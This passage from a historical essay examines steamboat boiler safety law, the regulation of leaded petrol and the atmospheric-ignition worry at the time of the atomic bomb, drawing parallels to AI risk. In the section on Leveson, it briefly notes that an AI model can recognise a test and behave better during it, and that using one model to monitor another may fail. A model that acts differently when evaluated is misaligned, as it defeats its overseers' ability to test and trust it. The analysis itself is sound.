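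The Institute also examined a safety device that French law required, a plug of soft alloy that was supposed to melt when a boiler overheated. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy and so change its melting point. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube, where the heat could reach it but the pressure could not. The inventor Cadwallader Evans developed a similar device, and by 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt reports that it apparently worked badly and that the boats' engineers, who thought it a nuisance and resented losing control of their machinery, had forced it out of use by the early 1860s.

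The findings were slow to reach the people who needed them. Only 500 separate copies of the Institute's report were printed. In 1840 the Senate committee still blamed explosions on spray turning to steam in an overheated boiler, four years after the Institute had published evidence against the idea. The commissioner of patents finally included long extracts from the Institute's report in an 1849 report, which had a print run of 10,000. In its account of the losses of 1860, Scientific American still repeated the explanation that pumping water into an overheated boiler had blown up the *Globe* at a Chicago dock.

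### A weak law and a stronger one

On 25 April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle*, reputedly the fastest boat on the rivers, exploded as it left a landing near Cincinnati. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts the dead at 81, the Senate committee at 120, and Langlois and colleagues at 151. Estimates of the national death toll for roughly 1816 to 1848 vary almost as much. A 1993 study by Denault gives 2,221, the patent commissioner 2,562, and a history by Louis Hunter 3,270.

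The Senate had already passed a safety bill that January, and the House agreed to one after the *Moselle* explosion. White argues that Congress acted out of fear of sudden, random death, and that Americans' general view of regulation had not changed.

The act of 1838 required an inspection of every boiler twice a year but set no standard for it. The inspectors lived on the five-dollar fees that owners paid them, and the Senate committee reported that some issued certificates without going aboard. The act also required crews to open the safety valve when they stopped. The committee pointed out that this let the water boil away faster if nobody was pumping more in, so it could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. The act also required courts to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little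 money to be worth suing, which is a reason to doubt that liability alone is enough.

The committee also explained why self-interest had not been enough. Most owners ran their boats through agents and judged them by the profits. Insurance reduced the owners' risk but not the passengers'. Engineers, the crew members who ran the boilers, got used to danger. Many had trained for as little as three months, because the trade was growing faster than the supply of skilled people.

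In 1852 Congress set up a federal Steamboat Inspection Service. Its inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which reveals weak iron without risking a steam explosion. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case, use iron plate stamped with its quality and keep their boilers supplied with water. The law also limited pressure, to 110 psi according to Langlois and colleagues and 150 according to Bernhardt. Bernhardt adds that crews usually ran at 175 to 200, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could keep them to 170.

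Some owners had pushed for licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest it may have freed them from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each owner saved money by hiring unqualified engineers as long as the others could do the same. They offer this only as a possibility, because licensing also shifted some training costs to the government and the engineers.

The law did not cover boilers on land, where explosions continued. In 1905 they killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had enforced high standards for boilers since the late nineteenth century.

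### Falling risk and rising deaths

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke presented the explosions as the failure of an unregulated industry. In his account, as the deaths mounted, people stopped believing that owners' self-interest would protect the public, and the government stepped in with better and better rules. Langlois and colleagues doubt that the industry was failing. Using Denault's figures for the western rivers, they calculate that deaths from explosions fell from 1.15 per million person-miles in 1830 to 0.04 in 1860, where a person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

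Over the same years traffic grew about 19-fold. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives 171 deaths in 1830, 45 in 1840, 256 in 1850 and 111 in 1860. These calculations use about 149 million person-miles for 1830, which fits both the published rates and the neighbouring years. The traffic printed for 1830 repeats the 1828 figure and looks like a misprint. Using it would give 117 deaths in 1830 and 27-fold growth.

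1830 is a misleading place to start, because it was by far the most dangerous year in the series. The same calculation gives 10 deaths in 1829 and 12 in 1831. Grouping the years makes the pattern clearer:

| | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 18 |
| 1830–39 | 0.022 | 0.25 | 98 |
| 1840–49 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 84 |
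| 1850–52 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 215 |
| 1853–60 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 72 |

Langlois and colleagues are right that explosions per mile travelled were falling long before the act of 1852. By 1850–52 the rate was about 80 per cent lower than in the late 1820s. Deaths per mile fell by only 40 per cent, and less steadily, because boats had become bigger and more crowded. The average explosion killed about 5 people in the late 1820s and 15 in 1850–52. Traffic grew 20-fold between the two periods, so annual deaths rose 12-fold.

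A passenger in 1851 was therefore safer on a given trip than one in 1826, even though explosions were killing far more people. Whether the industry was failing depends on the measure. The risk per trip matters to someone deciding whether to travel, and the number of deaths matters to a government deciding how much effort to put into prevention.

The risk was also not unusually high by later standards. American cars in the mid-1920s killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles, more than twice the rate for steamboat boilers in the 1840s. This comparison somewhat understates the relative danger of steamboats, because cars often carried more than one person, so their death rate per passenger-mile was lower, and because the boiler rate leaves out the other dangers of steamboats. In 1840 the Senate committee counted 1,921 known deaths in steamboat accidents, 886 of them from explosions. Most of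 the rest came from fires, collisions and wrecks.

Langlois and colleagues also found that the act of 1852 worked, at least at first. Their main estimate, which allows for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding, implies about 65 per cent fewer explosions per mile. The act of 1838 had no detectable effect. There were 47 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with about 130 if the earlier pattern had continued. The gap was widest in 1853, when the expected rate was more than four times the actual rate. By 1860 the expected rate was less than twice the actual rate. The doctor pump, which spread at about the same time as the act, may explain some of the drop.

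Langlois and colleagues suggest that publicly funded research may have done more for safety than the rules. This is possible, but their evidence is thin. Explosions per mile were already falling before the Institute published anything, and few crews can have read its findings before 1849. When Langlois and colleagues tested for a sudden improvement in 1848 or 1850 instead of 1852, they found none, although such a test would not detect knowledge that spread gradually. The Institute's study also influenced Congress, so the effects of research and regulation are hard to separate.

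Much of the early improvement probably came from boilermakers and crews, who made many small changes as they learned what worked. Langlois and colleagues think more concentrated ownership also helped, since an owner with a larger share has more reason to train and supervise a crew. That can't explain improvement in the 1830s, when the proportion of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 to 32 per cent, before falling to 14 per cent by 1860.

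### How much was racing to blame?

Steamboat captains raced one another for glory and customers, often with their passengers cheering them on. In 1830 an engineering journal printed a story about a captain who jumped onto the safety valve to hold it shut and swore to win or blow up. The Senate committee thought a taste for racing partly explained the West's higher accident rate. Langlois and colleagues call racing "a legendary but perhaps debatable" cause of explosions.

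Their doubt is reasonable, because most explosions happened at or near docks. But some boats did explode while racing. The *Farmer* exploded in Galveston Bay in March 1853 while racing the *Neptune*, and US Deadly Events' *1853 — March 23, Steamer Farmer boiler explosion, racing, Galveston Bay, TX* gives a toll of 32 to 36. A federal inspector also blamed a race for an explosion that killed eight people on the *Prairie State*.

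An explosion at a dock could also be related to racing. White reports that another boat had recently come close to the *Moselle*'s speed, and that the captain wanted to protect the *Moselle*'s reputation. One man left in protest before the boat departed because he thought the crew careless. The *Moselle* blew up just after leaving a landing, so someone counting explosions by location would not link it to a race.

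Everyday competition probably did more harm than racing. Crews kept the fires going at every landing to save time, whether or not another boat was in sight. None of these sources shows how much of that haste came from competition and how much from owners wanting more trips out of each boat, which a monopolist would also have wanted.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson presented her paper in 1992 and published a version in 1994, when computers were taking over control of aircraft, medical machines and nuclear plants. She drew six parallels between boilers and software. Boilers had lagged behind engines, as methods of writing software lagged behind computer hardware. Engineers in both fields had little scientific understanding of why things failed, so their safety devices worked less well than they expected. Designers paid too little attention to the people and organisations that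 would use the machine. Operators got most of the blame for accidents. Many of the people doing the work lacked the right training.

The parallels about lagging knowledge fit trained neural networks better than they fit the software she was writing about, because nobody can trace a network's faults to particular lines of code. Researchers can test a model, as the Institute tested boilers, but a model, unlike a boiler, can recognise a test and behave better because of it.

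Her best example of a disappointing safety device is a method in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer follows the majority result. The method works only if the versions fail independently, and experiments cast doubt on whether they do. Using one trained model to check another has the same problem, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

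Leveson's point about users probably also applies here. She describes an airline that gave its maintenance staff a computer system to advise them. The staff came to depend on it and stopped making their own decisions, and the quality of their work fell. Their work improved again after the airline changed the system to provide only information, and only when asked.

The parallel about blame is looser, because a frontier company often runs the model it designed, although it can still blame its customers. The parallel about training hardly fits, because steamboat engineers lacked knowledge that other people had, while the specialists who build frontier AI are working at the limit of what anyone knows.

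Some of her advice would be hard to follow with AI. In the reprint from IEEE PSES, she recommends keeping safety-critical software simple and praises a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with only about 6,000 lines of code. A network with billions of weights can't be simple in that sense, though the controls around it might be. She also prefers safety engineering to campaigns against a technology, citing Elihu Thomson, who argued in the 1880s that safety devices for high-voltage electricity would give companies an advantage over competitors.

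Leveson noted that computers, unlike steam engines, were coming to control systems where even a few accidents could be disastrous. Steamboat builders could learn from hundreds of explosions, each confined to one boat and its surroundings, and it is uncertain whether AI would allow the same kind of learning. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argued that as systems become more destructive, engineers need to put more effort into preventing the first accident.

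## Leaded petrol, 1921–2021

The harm from leaded petrol was harder to notice than a boiler explosion because most of it happened gradually, to people who did not know they were taking in lead.

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. A harder squeeze gets more power out of each gallon, but it also makes the mixture hotter, and some of it may ignite by itself before the flame arrives. Drivers hear this as a knock, and it wastes power and can damage the engine. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented knocking.

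Charles Kettering ran GM's research, and Thomas Midgley led the team. According to Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, they had been looking for a remedy for engine knock since 1916 and already knew of alternatives to lead. Adding 10 to 20 per cent ethanol worked just as well. So did benzene, though it is also poisonous, and oil companies were learning to refine petrol that knocked less without additives. In an internal memo of 1922, Midgley called alcohol "the fuel of the future".

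Lead was more profitable than ethanol. A penny's worth treated a gallon of petrol, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM could patent its use of lead but not ethanol, which is easy to distil from grain, as *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024) points out. GM also wanted a better fuel to help it overtake Ford, which made nearly half the cars Americans bought before 1920. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) explains that GM planned to do this with bigger, faster cars than Ford's cheap Model T.

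Ethanol was not obviously too expensive. In 1925 Ford reported a production cost of 10 to 20 cents a gallon, so the ethanol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost between 1 and 4 cents and would have replaced some of the petrol. Supply is harder to judge. Alfred Sloan, the president of GM, said America could not spare enough grain. Kovarik shows that some two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol in fuel, but that doesn't show that American producers could have supplied enough to replace a tenth of the country's petrol.

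### What people knew when sales began

Doctors had known for centuries that lead poisoned the people who worked with it. Alice Hamilton, a pioneer of industrial medicine, had found more than 500 cases in Illinois alone. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang near the ground in busy streets.

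One official there proposed experiments. Rosner and Markowitz report that the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General, who led the Service, then asked the chemical company DuPont, GM's partner, whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923.

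Nobody knew what small doses of lead did over many years to people who never felt ill. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that they lowered children's IQ. The companies therefore neglected a known danger while unaware of another that turned out to be much larger. At least one critic, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, came close to guessing the larger danger. In a speech of April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

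### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

Concentrated tetraethyl lead attacks the brain quickly. Workers who made it snatched at insects that weren't there, and some died in straitjackets. Kovarik counts seven deaths at GM's plant in Dayton and DuPont's in New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, and few outsiders connected them. In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers in a new unit at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died and 35 became severely ill. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) gives a total of 13 to 15 deaths for the three plants, while *The Ethyl conflict & the media* gives at least 17.

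DuPont's engineers had visited Bayway that September and thought its precautions "grossly inadequate". Midgley blamed careless workers. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel.

The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the US Bureau of Mines published a study that exposed animals to exhaust fumes and found little danger to the public. GM had paid for the study, and Rosner and Markowitz describe how the terms changed. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to send manuscripts to GM for "comment and criticism". In August the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had just set up to sell the additive, asked to add the word "approval",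 and the Bureau agreed. Hamilton objected that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated, so lead dust could not build up as it would in a street.

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for the 20th. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God", and the companies argued that they had no alternative to it. Four months later Howard wrote privately to Kettering that benzene blends were at least as good as leaded petrol.

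Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised the companies, promised that they would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but said they would not give up something so useful on the basis of opinion. The position that critics must demonstrate harm before anyone limits a product's use became known as the Kehoe rule. Henderson instead wanted no general sale until someone had proved the additive harmless. Most of the public health specialists did not go that far. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. He was right, but the fuel had been on sale for only 27 months, so those statistics could hardly have revealed a slow poison.

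Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on Alan Loeb to explain why the rule suited Ethyl. The company lost nothing if leaded petrol was safe, and if it was harmful, Ethyl would keep the profits while the public bore the harm for the decades that proof would take. But the rule's defenders had a serious argument. One wrote in 1975 that nobody can be certain a substance is absolutely safe, so demanding such proof could keep almost anything off the market.

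The conference asked for an independent study at public expense. The Surgeon General's committee examined 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

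None of the drivers had used leaded petrol for more than about two years. The researchers found some damaged red blood cells but no outward signs of poisoning, and after seven months the committee saw "at present no good grounds" for a ban. To estimate the public's exposure, the committee relied on a test by Ethyl suggesting that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik points out that lead builds up in an engine only at first, so the test understated long-run exposure.

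The committee knew its study was too short. It warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and urged Congress to fund more research. *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* adds that many of its members thought the study "half baked". The government did not fund the follow-up, and sales resumed in 1926. Newspapers reported that the committee had cleared leaded petrol, and by 1930 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

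### Forty years of research by the seller

The industry paid for the follow-up research instead. Most of the money went to Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who ran a laboratory that the lead industry had built for him at the University of Cincinnati. The university paid him a dollar a year, and the industry paid the rest of his salary. For decades he had nearly all the data on the subject.

Kehoe taught that lead was a natural part of the body, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that it did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Some of his findings came from volunteers who ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. But his evidence that lead was natural depended on his comparison groups. One consisted of workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive. When critics said that these men had been exposed too, he tested farmers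 in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well. Needleman explains that the villagers were eating from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes and dismissed its importance.

An outsider, Clair Patterson, found the error. He was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Stray lead kept spoiling his measurements, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. There he could measure lead in deep-sea tuna, ancient mummies and layers of Greenland ice, and see how much there had been before industry. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount, and argued that the level Kehoe called normal was typical but not natural.

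Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing the paper so that others could demolish it. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive, which was probably true because hardly anyone else had been able to get money for the work. Patterson told the senators that public health agencies had failed in their duty by investigating the danger jointly with the companies that sold the product.

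Patterson later said that men from Ethyl offered him research money if his results would help them, and that he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute after he refused. Needleman, the psychiatrist who tells this story, was not a neutral historian. His own study linked lead in schoolchildren's teeth to worse performance at school, and a scientist working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating the data. Official inquiries cleared him. The main facts about who paid Kehoe don't depend on Needleman's account, because Kehoe boasted to the Senate that the makers of lead additives had financed most of the research on lead in the general population.

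### The phase-out

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut exhaust pollutants other than lead by 90 per cent. They chose to use catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so new cars needed unleaded petrol from about 1975. GM was free to make this choice because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

The government was also moving against lead on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes the limits that the new Environmental Protection Agency first proposed in 1972. The agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the limits, ruling that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The decision ended the Kehoe rule for petrol, three years before there was convincing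 evidence linking low doses to lower IQ.

American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead a gallon in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams in 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Over about twenty years, the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre to 3.6. It is hard to say how long lead would have stayed in petrol if it had not damaged catalytic converters.

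Other countries took longer. According to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*, 58 per cent of the children tested in Shanghai had blood lead levels above 10 micrograms per decilitre when the city began its phase-out in 1997. A year later, the share was 26 per cent. China banned leaded petrol nationwide in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for road cars, stopped in July 2021, nearly a century after Clark's warning. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

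### Counting a harm that nobody could see

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 each. They used blood tests from a national survey of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. They had no such tests for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted the population into seven bands by blood lead level, multiplied the number of people in each band by a typical IQ loss taken from an international study, and added up the results.

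About 4.7 million people were in the highest band, above 30 micrograms per decilitre, and lost an average of 7.4 points each. Their combined loss was 35 million points, only about 4 per cent of the total. Nearly all the loss was among people with less lead in their blood, whose doctors would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Small losses matter more across a population than in one child. People born from 1966 to 1970 lost an estimated 5.9 IQ points to lead on average. IQ tests are scaled so that about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. If everyone's score fell by 5.9 points, that share would rise to 5.4 per cent, though no family could tell whether its own child was one of the extra cases.

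The total IQ loss is much less certain than it looks. McFarland and colleagues give a margin of error for the number of people exposed (170 million, give or take 2.8 million) but none in their main text for the IQ points. They assume that a given amount of leaded petrol raised children's blood lead as much in the 1950s as in the 1980s. By the 1980s, decades of fallout had built up in city soil, so the early estimates could be too high. The method may also miss some children who were exposed to a lot of lead from paint or pipes. The later blood tests pick up lead from every source, so petrol did not cause the whole loss.

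Claire Ernhart, one of the international study's original collaborators, objected that three of its four measures of exposure showed no significant link with IQ among children with low peak lead levels. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had decided in advance to focus on whichever measure predicted IQ best. That is a defensible way to avoid testing too many things, but it may somewhat exaggerate the effect. A loss in the hundreds of millions of IQ points still seems likely, though the published figure of 824,097,690 is far too precise.

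### Was it a race?

Competition seems to explain some of the early haste. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told his technical director to treat production "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* says that Kettering hurried because oil companies had begun to sell high-octane petrol without lead. Rushing a poisonous process into production probably contributed to the factory deaths.

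Competition explains much less of what happened after 1926. Ethyl held the patents, and its owners were partners. It had also stopped selling for about a year, while other companies were free to sell alternatives, and it still went on to dominate the market. Competition therefore doesn't always stop a company from waiting, though a company with patents risks less by waiting than most. The pause did little good, because the only study done during it was too short to detect a slow poison.

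The misplaced burden of proof was probably the bigger fault. After the deaths at Bayway made the danger to workers undeniable, Ethyl adopted the factory safety measures that the Surgeon General's committee recommended. It did nothing comparable for the public, whose injuries nobody could identify. The steamboat act of 1838 had put the burden of proof on owners, but only after an explosion, and leaded petrol never caused a comparably obvious accident among the public.

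### How writers on AI use the case

Specialists warned the companies about lead in 1922, and the men at Bayway went mad from it in 1924, although researchers discovered its low-dose effects only later. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is therefore only half right to list lead among the substances that people thought safe until its effects on the nervous system came to light. Leaded petrol is less useful as a comparison for AI's hidden flaws than as an example of companies selling something while refusing to look for a danger they had good reason to expect.

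Changing Lanes uses leaded petrol as a rough comparison for AI that does harm through carelessness. The essay's examples include an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to prefer men, and AI companions that could further isolate lonely people. Companions seem the closer match, since a slight loss of friendships across millions of users would be as hard to trace to a product as a few IQ points lost to lead. The essay advises listening to critics before a system becomes widespread. Hamilton and Henderson deserved a better hearing than they got, but people remember them because they were right. Critics have also raised alarms about technologies that turned out to be fairly harmless.

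The control of research is a more worrying parallel, because AI companies still do much of the safety testing on their own models. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* makes the comparison with tobacco instead of lead. It cites a 2020 study of a few leading universities, in which 88 per cent of the AI faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. That measure is broad enough to count a single small grant. AI Frontiers also concedes that some company leaders warn of AI's dangers, which Kehoe never did with lead. AI research is also spread over many more laboratories than lead research was, so a researcher in Patterson's position today would have more places to seek funding.

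Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) argues that the burden of proof should now lie with those who say the market will deal with the harms of technology, because industries have so often been wrong when they said regulation would ruin them. The history of lead supports moving the burden, but not demanding proof of complete safety, which no AI company could supply. American courts upheld limits on lead under a standard that required regulators to have good evidence of a risk, but not to prove the damage before acting.

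## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1942–1954

Unlike the sellers of leaded petrol, the American physicists who built the atomic bomb investigated beforehand whether a single explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone.

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, brought a few theorists together at Berkeley, California, to judge whether such a bomb would work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) repeats the traditional account that the group quickly agreed it would and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses the heat of a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far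 more energy.

Edward Teller, one of the theorists, asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause another, the burning might spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

Hans Bethe, who was there, recalled in a 1991 interview that Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

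### Why the air does not burn

A fire spreads only if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes. Nitrogen does not meet this condition, for two reasons. First, each nucleus carries seven positive charges, so two nuclei repel each other strongly and react only if they collide at enormous speed. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, which is much too cool for that to happen often. Second, the nuclei share their energy with the electrons around them, and the hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

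Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this argument in a secret report of August 1946, known as LA-602. Where they lacked data, they assumed the most dangerous case. For example, they assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely outcome would release. Even so, the air in their calculations lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees.

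The margin is as small as a factor of 1.6 only at a temperature tens of thousands of times higher than a bomb produces in air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also calculated that the smallest volume of air that could sustain the reaction was about 1,000 cubic metres. Heating that much air to the necessary temperature would take the energy from the complete fission of about 1.5 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first atomic bomb, tested in New Mexico in July 1945 under the code name Trinity, fissioned about a kilogram. A bigger fireball would not help the reaction much, because X-rays leaving it would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

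At the time of the Trinity test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured this in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose, and found the reaction less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that, for security reasons, nobody told these physicists directly why their results mattered.

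LA-602 left open the possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. It also left out a reaction that did take place. Neutrons from bomb tests turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere had doubled. This reaction could not have ignited the air, but its omission shows that experts can miss one reaction while checking for another.

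### "Three in a million"

Popular accounts often say that the scientists accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 *American Weekly* article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

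No known calculation produced that number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 gives no probability and no basis for calculating one. Bethe gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected the article. That inference seems right, but the figure is then evidence of what one administrator thought years later, and there is no sign that Los Alamos ever set such a limit.

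If Compton meant it, the limit was not strict. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all meant about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. Bethe said that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics. But before the test, other people could be sure of that only to the extent that they trusted Bethe and his colleagues not to have made a serious mistake.

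### A check by the people who wanted the bomb

The ignition question shows that scientists in a hurry can take a catastrophic risk seriously. They raised it themselves, reported it to a superior and put good people to work on it. They could also describe the feared event precisely and knew most of the physics, advantages that people assessing other new technologies often lack.

The conditions for the check were poor. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) notes that wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and that the scientists wanted a bomb for their country, so they may have been too ready to believe it was safe. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, and a third could have argued against going ahead. Kent wants people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before an experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake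 in it, but nobody did anything like that in 1942.

LA-602 is dated 13 months after Trinity, and earlier work by Konopinski and Teller seems never to have been published. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions at the time of Trinity relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to make it look safe by comparison, but his statement is still some evidence that the calculations before the test were less solid than Bethe remembered.

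If a nuclear test could have ignited the atmosphere, everyone would have shared the danger. American care would not have protected anyone from a less careful rival, since a German test could have started the fire as easily as an American one. Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might run out of control, and getting no final answer. Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

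### A race with a rival who had dropped out

The project began because scientists feared a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and many of the physicists who pressed Britain and the United States to act were Jewish refugees from Europe. In June 1942 Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

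Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, shows that Compton had no intelligence reports to support this forecast. He assumed that the Germans were as clever and as well informed as the Americans. They were, but at about the time the United States decided to build a bomb, Germany concluded that the effort would be too great and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. It kept only a modest research programme on reactors.

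The Allies learned this gradually:

| Date | What the Allies believed |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton fears German bombs in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the American project, agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but will not rule it out |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, tells members of Congress that "we had been in a serious race", in the past tense |
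| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission to inspect captured laboratories, finds that Germany has no bomb and no prospect of one soon |
| Spring 1945 | The capture of German scientists and materials convinces Groves |

According to Ord, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three. Nearly all the spending therefore came after Germany had stopped trying to build one. *Are you really in a race?* treats the bomb project as one of two American races against an imaginary opponent. The other was the rush to build long-range missiles from 1957, when officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), officials then sidelined Army and Navy doubts about the Soviet lead.

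The first of these races was defensible at first. Wellerstein thinks fears of a German bomb were arguably justified until 1942, when Germany and the United States were in similar positions. Groves also couldn't conclude that Germany had no bomb project just because spies had failed to find one. But that reasoning would have justified continuing whatever the spies reported, and it suited Groves, whose job was to finish the bomb.

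### Why the work went on

By late 1944 the project had other purposes. A bomb might end the war with Japan. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that planning to use the bomb on Japan would change the emphasis of the work. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from building a weapon to deter Germany to building one to use first against a country without a bomb. Some veterans of the project told Arjun Makhijani that they could not recall scientists discussing targets until well into 1945.

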